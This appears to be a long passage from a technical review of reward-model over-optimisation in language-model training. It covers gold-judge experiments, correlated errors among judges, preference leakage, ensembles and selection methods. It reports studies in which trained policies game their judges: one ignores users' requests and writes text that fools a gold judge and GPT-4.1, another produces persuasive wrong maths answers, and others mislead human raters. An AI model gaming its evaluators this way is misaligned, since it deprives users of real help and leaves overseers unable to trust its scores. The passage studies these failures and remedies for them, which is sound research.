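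A gold judge is also more consistent than people. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained reward models on crowdworkers' preferences, optimised policies against them with PPO, best-of-n and a related method, and had crowdworkers evaluate the results. The human win rate rose and then fell as the reward models' scores climbed, as it had for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training preferences and the evaluation, the win rate didn't fall.

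The decline reappeared when Dubois and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's 13 judges instead and reversed a quarter of the training labels at random. They suggest that inconsistent labels produce worse reward models, which are easier to over-optimise. Most of the gold-judge experiments use labels with no random errors, so quality may peak sooner with real reward models than in those experiments. The human results show the same rise and fall, but Dubois and colleagues didn't fit either of Gao and colleagues' formulas to them.

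Researchers can also test for over-optimisation without a gold judge by using tasks with checkable answers. Frick and colleagues used reward models to pick from up to 32 solutions to programming problems and found over-optimisation with many of the models, even though best-of-32 is at most 2.5 nats from the starting policy.

### Results with current models

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the gold-judge design with Qwen3 models and creative writing. The paper used generative judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion, through a form of DPO in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, and its comparisons were used to give each policy an Elo rating.

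Larger judges again produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Over-optimisation also occurred, with one policy's gold rating reaching 803 and then falling to 501 by the end of training, below the 542 of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge. With judges that reasoned before answering, the largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps, the next largest after about 320, and the two smallest after about 460, near the end of the run. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies simply did better. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had no effect on where the peak fell, but they measured distance in nats rather than training steps, so the results aren't directly comparable.

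Weakening the restraint on divergence raised the gold rating from 357 at the strongest restraint to 1,122 at the weakest. This fits Gao and colleagues' curves if all the policies were still in the range where the gold rating rises with divergence. The recorded divergences were below 1 nat, but Raychev and colleagues had smoothed them and don't consider them reliable enough to locate a safe limit.

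The gold judge agreed with Reddit voters on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but no one checked whether people liked the policies' stories. In one setting with a high gold rating, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line.

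## Does a second judge notice what the training judge misses?

Developers usually guard against over-optimisation by measuring the win rate with a held-out judge, which took no part in training or selection. This works to the extent that the held-out judge and the training judge make different mistakes. As with a gold judge, any mistake they share can raise the policy's win rate with both, even if its responses are no better.

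### When a held-out judge works

In the earlier best-of-n illustration, a judge with 75% accuracy picked the best of 16 responses. It reported a win rate of 94%, when the true win rate was 83%. Suppose a second judge with the same accuracy compares the selected responses with new ones from the starting policy, and let c be the correlation between the two judges' errors. The correlation between their scores is then (1 + c)/2. Using that in place of ρ in the formula for the true win rate gives the win rate that the second judge reports:

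| Correlation between the judges' errors | Win rate from the second judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 0.4 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 91% |
| 1 | 94% |

A second judge with independent errors understates the improvement, because random errors move any win rate towards 50%. Errors it shares with the training judge raise the measured win rate again. When the correlation between the two judges' errors is 0.4, these effects cancel, so the second judge can give the correct win rate by coincidence.

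*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) used held-out judges and shows why they are valuable. To improve reward models with synthetic training data, the team had the starting policy write 64 responses to each prompt. An existing judge picked the best and worst, and the team added that pair to the reward model's training set. To test each resulting reward model, they had it select the best of 64 responses and compared its selections with single responses from the starting policy.

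Any reward model would have given its own selections a win rate of about 98%, whatever their quality, so Pace and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on the human preferences in the test set, which the reward models had not seen. On Reddit summaries, this evaluator gave a win rate of 85.2% to the selections of an ordinary reward model and 90.4% to those of the improved one. The team also prompted GPT-4 to compare the responses. One rival method needed a language model to label preferences, and they used Google's PaLM 2 for this to keep GPT-4 out of training.

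The evaluator was only partly separate from the reward models it assessed. They were different sizes of the same language model, T5, and learned from different parts of the same datasets. Training on different pairs protects against errors that a reward model picks up from particular examples, but both models still learn habits that the labellers show throughout a dataset, such as favouring confident wording. The evaluator was also only moderately accurate, at 65% to 71% depending on the dataset.

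### A gold judge that missed the problem

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-judge experiment with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It gave each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9.

The team used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 models as training judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores (a form of distillation). The team then used reinforcement learning to train them further to predict the scores.

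These judges trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually reached the maximum training score of 9, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge generally delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both training and gold scores rose. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The scores alone suggested that reasoning judges had solved over-optimisation.

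Liu and colleagues then read 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently failed to do what users asked and instead wrote text aimed at the judge, presenting its failure to help as the correct behaviour. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times, including rules against this tactic, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

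The same policy also misled GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard's second version, it scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter model that ignored its users' requests, yet it scored just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's "hard prompts", but another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs, used similar tactics and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so this kind of training doesn't always produce a policy that misleads a judge so effectively.

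### Why agreement gave no warning

A training judge's agreement with the gold judge was a poor predictor of how training with that judge would affect a policy. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also accounts for how far apart two scores are. The table shows alpha multiplied by 100.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
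|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, without distillation | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, with distillation | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, with distillation | 89.3 | High |

The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the gold scores of the policies trained with these two judges moved in opposite directions. The gold judge gave one Llama policy low scores and the other high scores, although neither served users well.

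The reasoning judges trained without distillation help explain the difference. They learned from the gold judge's scores but not its reasoning, and the gold scores of policies trained against them fell, as they did with non-reasoning judges. The gold judge therefore failed to detect exploitation only when the training judge had also learned from its reasoning. Distillation probably passed on the gold judge's weaknesses as well as its strengths, so tactics that worked on the training judge also worked on the gold judge.

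Judges distilled from brief reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, also led to worse gold scores than judges whose reasoning averaged 982 tokens.

Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama policy misled GPT-4.1, which supplied none of the reasoning. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may have similar weaknesses. The Arena-Hard result doesn't show how a judge from another developer would have scored the same responses.

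### Wrong answers that convince other judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested judges from other developers, using school-level maths problems with known answers. During training, Qwen3-4B was both policy and judge (self-play). It wrote several answers to each problem, judged which were correct without seeing the solution, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou used a short answer format to suppress its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit.

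Training raised the share of the policy's answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou extended training to five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy didn't measurably improve. In a control run, the policy learned from the real solutions instead of the judge's verdicts. The acceptance rate didn't become inflated and accuracy rose slightly, so the inflation came from optimising against the judge.

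Zhou then gave the same answers to other judges. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted and its Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge that guesses.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
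| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Unanimous vote of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The policy never trained against Gemma or Llama, but both accepted more of its wrong answers after training. Llama's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by only 9 percentage points, but it also accepted fewer of the correct answers, so it ended up almost as bad as the training judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Correcting the later results with these judges' error rates measured before training would have given badly wrong estimates.

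Requiring a unanimous vote didn't help much. After training, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, modestly more than the 497 or so expected if their verdicts had been independent. Most of the problem was that each judge separately became easier to convince, which a vote can't undo.

The size of the effect depends on how often the policy is wrong. A judge's approval rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most the policy's error rate, which happens when the judge accepts every answer. When the policy reasoned step by step and began with an accuracy of 84%, the gap after training was 9 points instead of 74. On a set of factual questions where the policy was 89% accurate, the judge didn't overstate accuracy at all. The effect also varied between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, approval became inflated in three of five runs.

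Qwen3-4B caught far more of these errors when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer. In Zhou's test, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers this way, but 72% when told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful. The candidate answer was visible in both cases, so the judge could solve the problems but tended to accept the answer it was shown. Training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer also prevented the inflation, but it didn't make the policy more accurate.

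This method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be checked by exact match. On programming tasks, committing to a solution before judging made an 8-billion-parameter judge more reliable but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. Essays and advice have no single answer to match, so the method is hard to apply to the open-ended requests that most win rates cover.

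### How often strong judges err together

Judges share many errors even on responses that nobody has optimised. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the mistakes of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For two judges with the same error rate e and error correlation ρ:

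probability that the second judge is wrong when the first is wrong = e + ρ(1 − e)

If two frontier judges each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second judge misses 60% of the first one's mistakes, even though it is right on 92% of pairs overall. If their errors were independent, it would miss only 8% of them. These figures describe right-or-wrong verdicts, so they don't correspond directly to the score correlations in the best-of-16 example.

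Using judges from different developers didn't make their errors more independent. Across all the frontier judges in the study, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.42 when they came from different developers and 0.40 when both were Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was 0.07. But the small judges were right on only about 66% of response pairs, so they often disagreed with a frontier judge that was right.

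Adding more judges brings less evidence than the number of votes suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent judges is 1.4 for the three frontier judges and 3.5 for a panel of ten open-weight judges with a correlation of 0.21. Hossain and colleagues show how ignoring this correlation can mislead an evaluator. They repeatedly drew 100 pairs and tested whether the ten open-weight judges significantly favoured one side. On one subject, they got a significant result 79% of the time when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, but only 52% of the time when they treated each pair as one observation.

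*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On one dataset, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Adding more judges would barely help, because if their errors were equally correlated, the effective number would never exceed 2.6.

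### Where the shared errors come from

Judges from different developers may make the same errors because they learned from much of the same text, or because strong models find the same questions difficult. Neither explanation is easy to test. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how well the open-weight judges did on each pair, the correlation among frontier judges on RewardBench 2 hardly changed. They also fine-tuned three small models with reinforcement learning to test whether that kind of training makes errors more alike, and the errors became slightly less alike. They don't claim to have identified the cause of the correlation.

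Models' mistakes seem to become more alike as the models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by measuring how often two models give the same answers, adjusted for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. This suggests that a more capable held-out judge can be more accurate than the one it replaces but less independent of an equally capable training judge.

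A model's similarity to the judge also affects the marks it gets. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy.

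*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains some of this favouritism: a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same wrong answer. The judge therefore tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. A judge from another developer avoids this extra favouritism but may still share many of the training judge's errors.

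### Preference leakage

A judge can also influence a policy through the training data, even if it scores no responses during training. Many developers train policies on responses written by a stronger model, and that model or a related one may later serve as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting bias preference leakage.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a smaller "student" model was trained on each set. The three large models then judged the students against each other. For a pair of judges, the leakage score starts with the win rate that one judge gives its own student, and measures the percentage by which it exceeds the average of the win rates both judges give that student. For example, if GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is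 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher. The final score averages this percentage over the two judges.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The near-zero score could mean that neither judge favoured its student, or that both judges favoured the same features. The score measures only differences between judges, so a shared preference cancels out.

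Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the model that wrote the training data and the judge, using the GPT-4o and Gemini students:

| Relationship between data writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

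An extra step between the judge and the student therefore removed little of the bias. A developer may not know about such a step, since few companies disclose what they trained their models on.

The bias depended on how the student learned. The score was 23.6% when the student imitated the generated responses and 5.2% when the large models only labelled preferences for DPO. Labelling preferences is closer to what a training judge does, so the higher score applies mainly to policies that learned by imitation.

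The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' responses, so recognition is unlikely to explain why they favoured them. A small classifier could tell which of the three students had written a response 82% of the time, so each had picked up distinctive habits. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were probably rewarding a style that resembled their own.

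### Are human raters a sufficient second judge?

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, reading the responses exposed a failure that both the gold judge and GPT-4.1 had missed. People can easily see when a response ignores the request, and the labellers who rejected the over-optimised Reddit summaries also had an obvious fault to judge by. Reading a sample of a policy's responses takes little effort and catches some failures that don't show up in any score.

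People do worse when a fault is hard to see. Zhou's paper cites evidence from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) that people, like reward models, can prefer a convincingly written response to a correct one. It also cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback can teach a policy to mislead its human evaluators, making it more convincing but no more correct.

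Suppose a policy answers half of its questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65%. If training makes its wrong answers persuasive enough for raters to approve 60% of them, the approval rate rises to 75%, although the policy still gets half of the questions wrong. The human win rate against the starting policy would probably rise too, and would accurately record the raters' preferences.

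Human raters can miss some of the training judge's errors because a reward model trained on their choices learns their mistakes as well as their standards. Optimising against the reward model encourages responses that only it overrates, which raters will notice, but also responses that people overrate too, which raters will approve. In this respect, raters are less independent of the training judge than they appear, even if they first see the policy's responses after training.

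Zhou's self-play results show the same pattern, with language models instead of human evaluators. An answer key hidden from both the policy and the judge revealed the problem.

Several people may be a better check than several language models, because people's errors are less alike. On the three datasets of sentence and story questions that Kohli used, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, and the human raters to 4.0 to 5.8. But this comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most of the 100 annotators had chosen. A mistake that most people make would count as correct, and a policy trained on human approval learns to exploit mistakes of that kind.

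## Which remedies reduce over-optimisation?

A panel of judges can also help during training, because the policy then has to score well with several judges instead of one. Other remedies are limiting how strongly a system selects for high scores, retraining the judge on the policy's latest responses, and looking for the judge's weaknesses before training starts. Developers can combine any of these with a KL penalty, more preference data or a larger judge, all of which postpone the decline in quality.

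### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining those scores: the mean, the minimum, and a variance-penalised score. The last is the mean minus λ times the variance, so it is lower when the models' scores differ more.

Suppose three judges score three answers. Answer A is good, B is a poor answer that only judge 1 overrates, and C is a poor answer that all three overrate. With λ = 0.5, the scores are:

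| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| C | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because judge 1's mistakenly high score for B outweighs the other two judges' low scores. The minimum and the variance-penalised score both rank A above B. C ranks first under every rule because the judges agree about it.

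*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the rules in common use are approximations or limiting cases of a single treatment of uncertain rewards. A standard formula for cautious scoring illustrates this:

cautious score = −(1/θ) × log(average of e^(−θ × score))

When θ is close to zero, this is the mean. A slightly larger θ gives approximately the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, and a very large θ gives the minimum, so choosing a rule means choosing how cautious to be.

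An ensemble can use the lowest score that any of its reward models gives a response, but reward model scores have no fixed zero. If one model scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, the minimum always comes from that model, and the ensemble is no better than a single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

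Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-judge experiment with ensembles of five reward models. Each ensemble's models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training pairs. In some experiments, the researchers also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

Best-of-n showed no over-optimisation when it used the ensemble's minimum or variance-penalised score, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. It did over-optimise the mean score when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by 70% to 75% with noisy ones.

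Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, which barely reduced quality. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty 20 times as large, and it noticeably lowered the final gold score.

### Why the members' pretraining matters

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensembles work better when their members differ more. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds and samples of text. They fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data. They could then compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

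All 25 reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same responses.

The table gives best-of-n win rates on Reddit summaries for the largest reward models, with scores combined by taking the mean. The evaluator was a still larger T5 reward model.

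| Judge used for selection | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so the team also prompted PaLM 2 to compare the responses. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles with different pretraining on this task. In reinforcement learning, its judgements showed more over-optimisation than the T5 evaluator's did, which suggests that the T5 evaluator shared some of the errors of the reward models used in training.

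The rule for combining the ensemble's scores mattered less than the choice of its members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, although cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models on summaries. Coste and colleagues got different results with noisy labels. Their main reward models were much smaller, with 44 million parameters.

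Ensembles of reward models did not prevent over-optimisation when every member made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, which made them harder to contradict but less informative.

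The preference data gave little reason for such large shifts towards lists and long summaries, yet all the ensemble members rewarded them, though not every list or long summary was necessarily worse. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty about borderline cases better than uncertainty about unfamiliar text, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

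Coste and colleagues' experiments may miss failures of this kind, because their ensembles could share the gold judge's errors.

### What averaging can't remove

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the limit mathematically. Suppose each judge's error has a part that all the judges share and an independent part of its own. With J judges:

variance of the average error = shared variance + individual variance / J

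Adding judges to an ensemble reduces only the error that differs from judge to judge. Disagreement between the judges also depends only on that error, so low variance across the ensemble is no evidence that its scores are right. If every judge overrates a response by 2 points, their scores are the same as if they had no shared error and the response were 2 points better. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as human labels or a checkable answer.

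In the earlier best-of-16 illustration, one judge with 75% accuracy gives a true win rate of 83%. Averaging five such judges raises it to 91% if their errors are independent, but only to 87% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give only 88%.

In a test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They also had five judges score 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. A very weak language model had written the answers, and about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer 10% of the time. This was 2.8 percentage points better than a single judge on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and no more elaborate rule for combining the scores did measurably better. The result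 fits the mathematics, but one task and one weak language model can't show how large the gain is elsewhere.

An ensemble needs less compute if it is built as one network with several output layers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a version with three output layers and reports that it also reduced over-optimisation in a gold-judge experiment. But the members of such an ensemble share almost all their weights, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest they would share many errors too.

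### Choosing n and softening the selection

Best-of-n can over-optimise simply because n is too large. In the earlier example of a judge that adds an enormous bonus to a random 1% of responses, the true win rate peaks when n is around 15. A developer who knew where the peak was could use that value of n without changing the judge.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds this point. It takes a sample of responses with both the judge's scores and true quality scores, and calculates which setting gives the highest average quality. The paper supports this with a theorem that average quality has at most one turning point as n increases.

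The theorem is too broad as stated, because it allows any relationship between score and quality. Suppose responses between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the judge's scores are good, those between the 99th and 99.99th are bad, and those above that are good again. The chance that best-of-n returns a good response is then 49% for n = 1, 90% for n = 10, 10% for n = 1,000 and nearly 100% for n = 100,000. The theorem does hold for best-of-n when, as is more typical, quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls.

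HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws the returned response at random and gives higher-scoring responses a greater chance:

probability of returning a response ∝ e^(λ × score)

With λ = 1 and three responses that score 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. Lowering λ to zero makes the choice completely random, and raising it brings the method closer to ordinary best-of-n. Softening the choice protects against small errors at the top of the ranking, but a response with an enormous bonus would still be chosen almost every time. In their analysis, Khalaf and colleagues avoid this by converting scores to percentiles, so that no response can be far ahead of the next.

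The third method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number from a Poisson distribution for each prompt and sets n, the number of responses sampled, to that number plus one. If the scores are spread evenly, the KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score. The method therefore approximates an ideal policy trained with a KL penalty, without having to train one.

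Khalaf and colleagues report that tuned settings beat ordinary best-of-n. The main drawback of HedgeTune is that it needs true quality scores. A developer can get these from an answer key for maths problems, but must usually get them from people for open-ended requests. The best setting may also change when the policy, the judge or the type of prompt changes.

### Pessimism about rare responses

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses a weakness in how developers measure a judge's error. They usually average the error over responses from the starting policy, which can hide large errors on responses that this policy rarely produces. Selecting from many responses makes those rare ones more likely to appear.

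The size of this risk depends on coverage, which measures how well the starting policy's responses represent those of the better policy a developer is aiming for. Suppose the better policy writes only the best 1% of the starting policy's responses. Each of those responses is then 100 times more probable under the better policy, so the coverage coefficient C is 100. (A larger coefficient means worse coverage.) If the judge's average squared error is ε², no method can guarantee to come closer to the better policy's quality than:

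¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.125. More computation can't remove a shortfall caused by the judge's errors.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can achieve the best possible guarantee only if coverage is strong for every response and n is well chosen, and that it gets worse once n is too large. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, makes the system less likely to return responses that the starting policy rarely writes. Its penalty grows with the ratio of a response's new probability to its original one, whereas a KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 6.9 when the ratio is 1,000.

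Under this stronger penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. Because the scores have a maximum, this factor does too, which limits how much any response's probability can increase, however large n is. The algorithm approximates this policy with rejection sampling, generating many responses and accepting each with a suitable probability.

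On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism didn't fall. A developer can therefore use the method without knowing the right n, but still has to choose the strength of the penalty. The system ignores useful scores if the penalty is too strong, and still selects overrated responses if it is too weak. The method also can't help when the judge overrates something that the starting policy writes often, such as a long answer.

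### Fresh labels for the judge

Retraining the judge corrects errors that the other methods are only meant to avoid. The developer collects responses from the current policy, asks people to compare them, adds the comparisons to the training data and retrains the judge. The developer then continues optimising the policy with the new judge, and can repeat the process.

One remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. This addresses distribution shift, the difference between the responses the reward model learned from and those it now has to score. If a policy has started to end every summary with a plea for help, the original data contains few examples of that habit, but the new comparisons contain many. Raters reject the bad summaries, and the reward model learns to score them lower. Stiennon and colleagues retrained their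 reward model this way before training their final summarisation policies.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how well judges trained on older language models' answers assess answers from newer models. They trained nine judges, combining three base models with three training methods, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult maths problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

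Every judge was less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of this drop could be because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. The effect of retraining is clearer evidence, because the old and new judges were given the same test. Judges trained on the newer models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than those trained on the older models' answers.

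Developers may not have to train a new judge from scratch each time. Singh and colleagues tried further training on new responses with three existing judges, and for two of them it worked almost as well. Judges trained only on newer responses also remained fairly accurate on older ones. But nearly all the judges did worse on prompts they hadn't seen in training, by up to 10 points, so new labels should cover new prompts as well as new responses.

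None of these models had been trained against the judges that scored them. Optimising a policy against a judge shifts it towards responses that the judge overrates, so the judge could lose accuracy faster. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a developer would need to retrain the judge.

Each round also takes money and time. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about 30 cents per comparison, and at that rate 10,000 new comparisons would cost about $3,000. Experts would cost much more. Training also has to wait for the labels unless it continues with the old judge. Singh and colleagues got their labels for free from answer keys. People can also approve a persuasive wrong answer, and retraining on their choices would then reinforce the error.

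### Audits before training

A developer can test a judge for weaknesses before training, but a list of weaknesses doesn't show which of them a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that this depends on the policy as well as the judge. Training can reinforce a flawed pattern only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of these rates, multiplied by the number of responses in each training step, the pattern's exposure:

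exposure = responses per step × share that contain the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. If 2% contain a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time, the exposure is 3.1 rewarded responses per step. A second pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time, but that appears in only 0.3% of responses, has an exposure of 0.7. An audit of the judge alone would flag the second pattern, even though the first is rewarded over four times as often.

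The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with whole-number answers. Each judge compared the policy's answers with the correct ones, and its verdicts were the only reward. The training method compared each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt.

The policy almost never wrote the 14 flawed patterns under study, so the team added each one to the policy's fine-tuning data at different rates, sometimes high and sometimes low.

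The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. The predictions from exposure also held in all six runs of a further experiment, in which the team seeded two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures. The acceptance rate alone still separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones quite well across runs, so exposure is most useful for predicting which pattern the policy will exploit first.

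A judge's accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge assessed about 98% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly and another about 93%, but the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. When a policy rarely finds the right answer, an accepted fake may be the only response in its group that earns a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. On easy problems, most genuine answers also earn a reward, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted fake had less than half as much influence on training.

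Finding the weakness that the policy is most likely to exploit is only a partial remedy. When the team blocked the pattern that had dominated an earlier run, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one small policy, and in the main runs the seeded patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In control runs without seeding, the policy didn't exploit the judge. This kind of audit can measure only patterns that are already known, and a larger policy writing essays or giving advice could find others.

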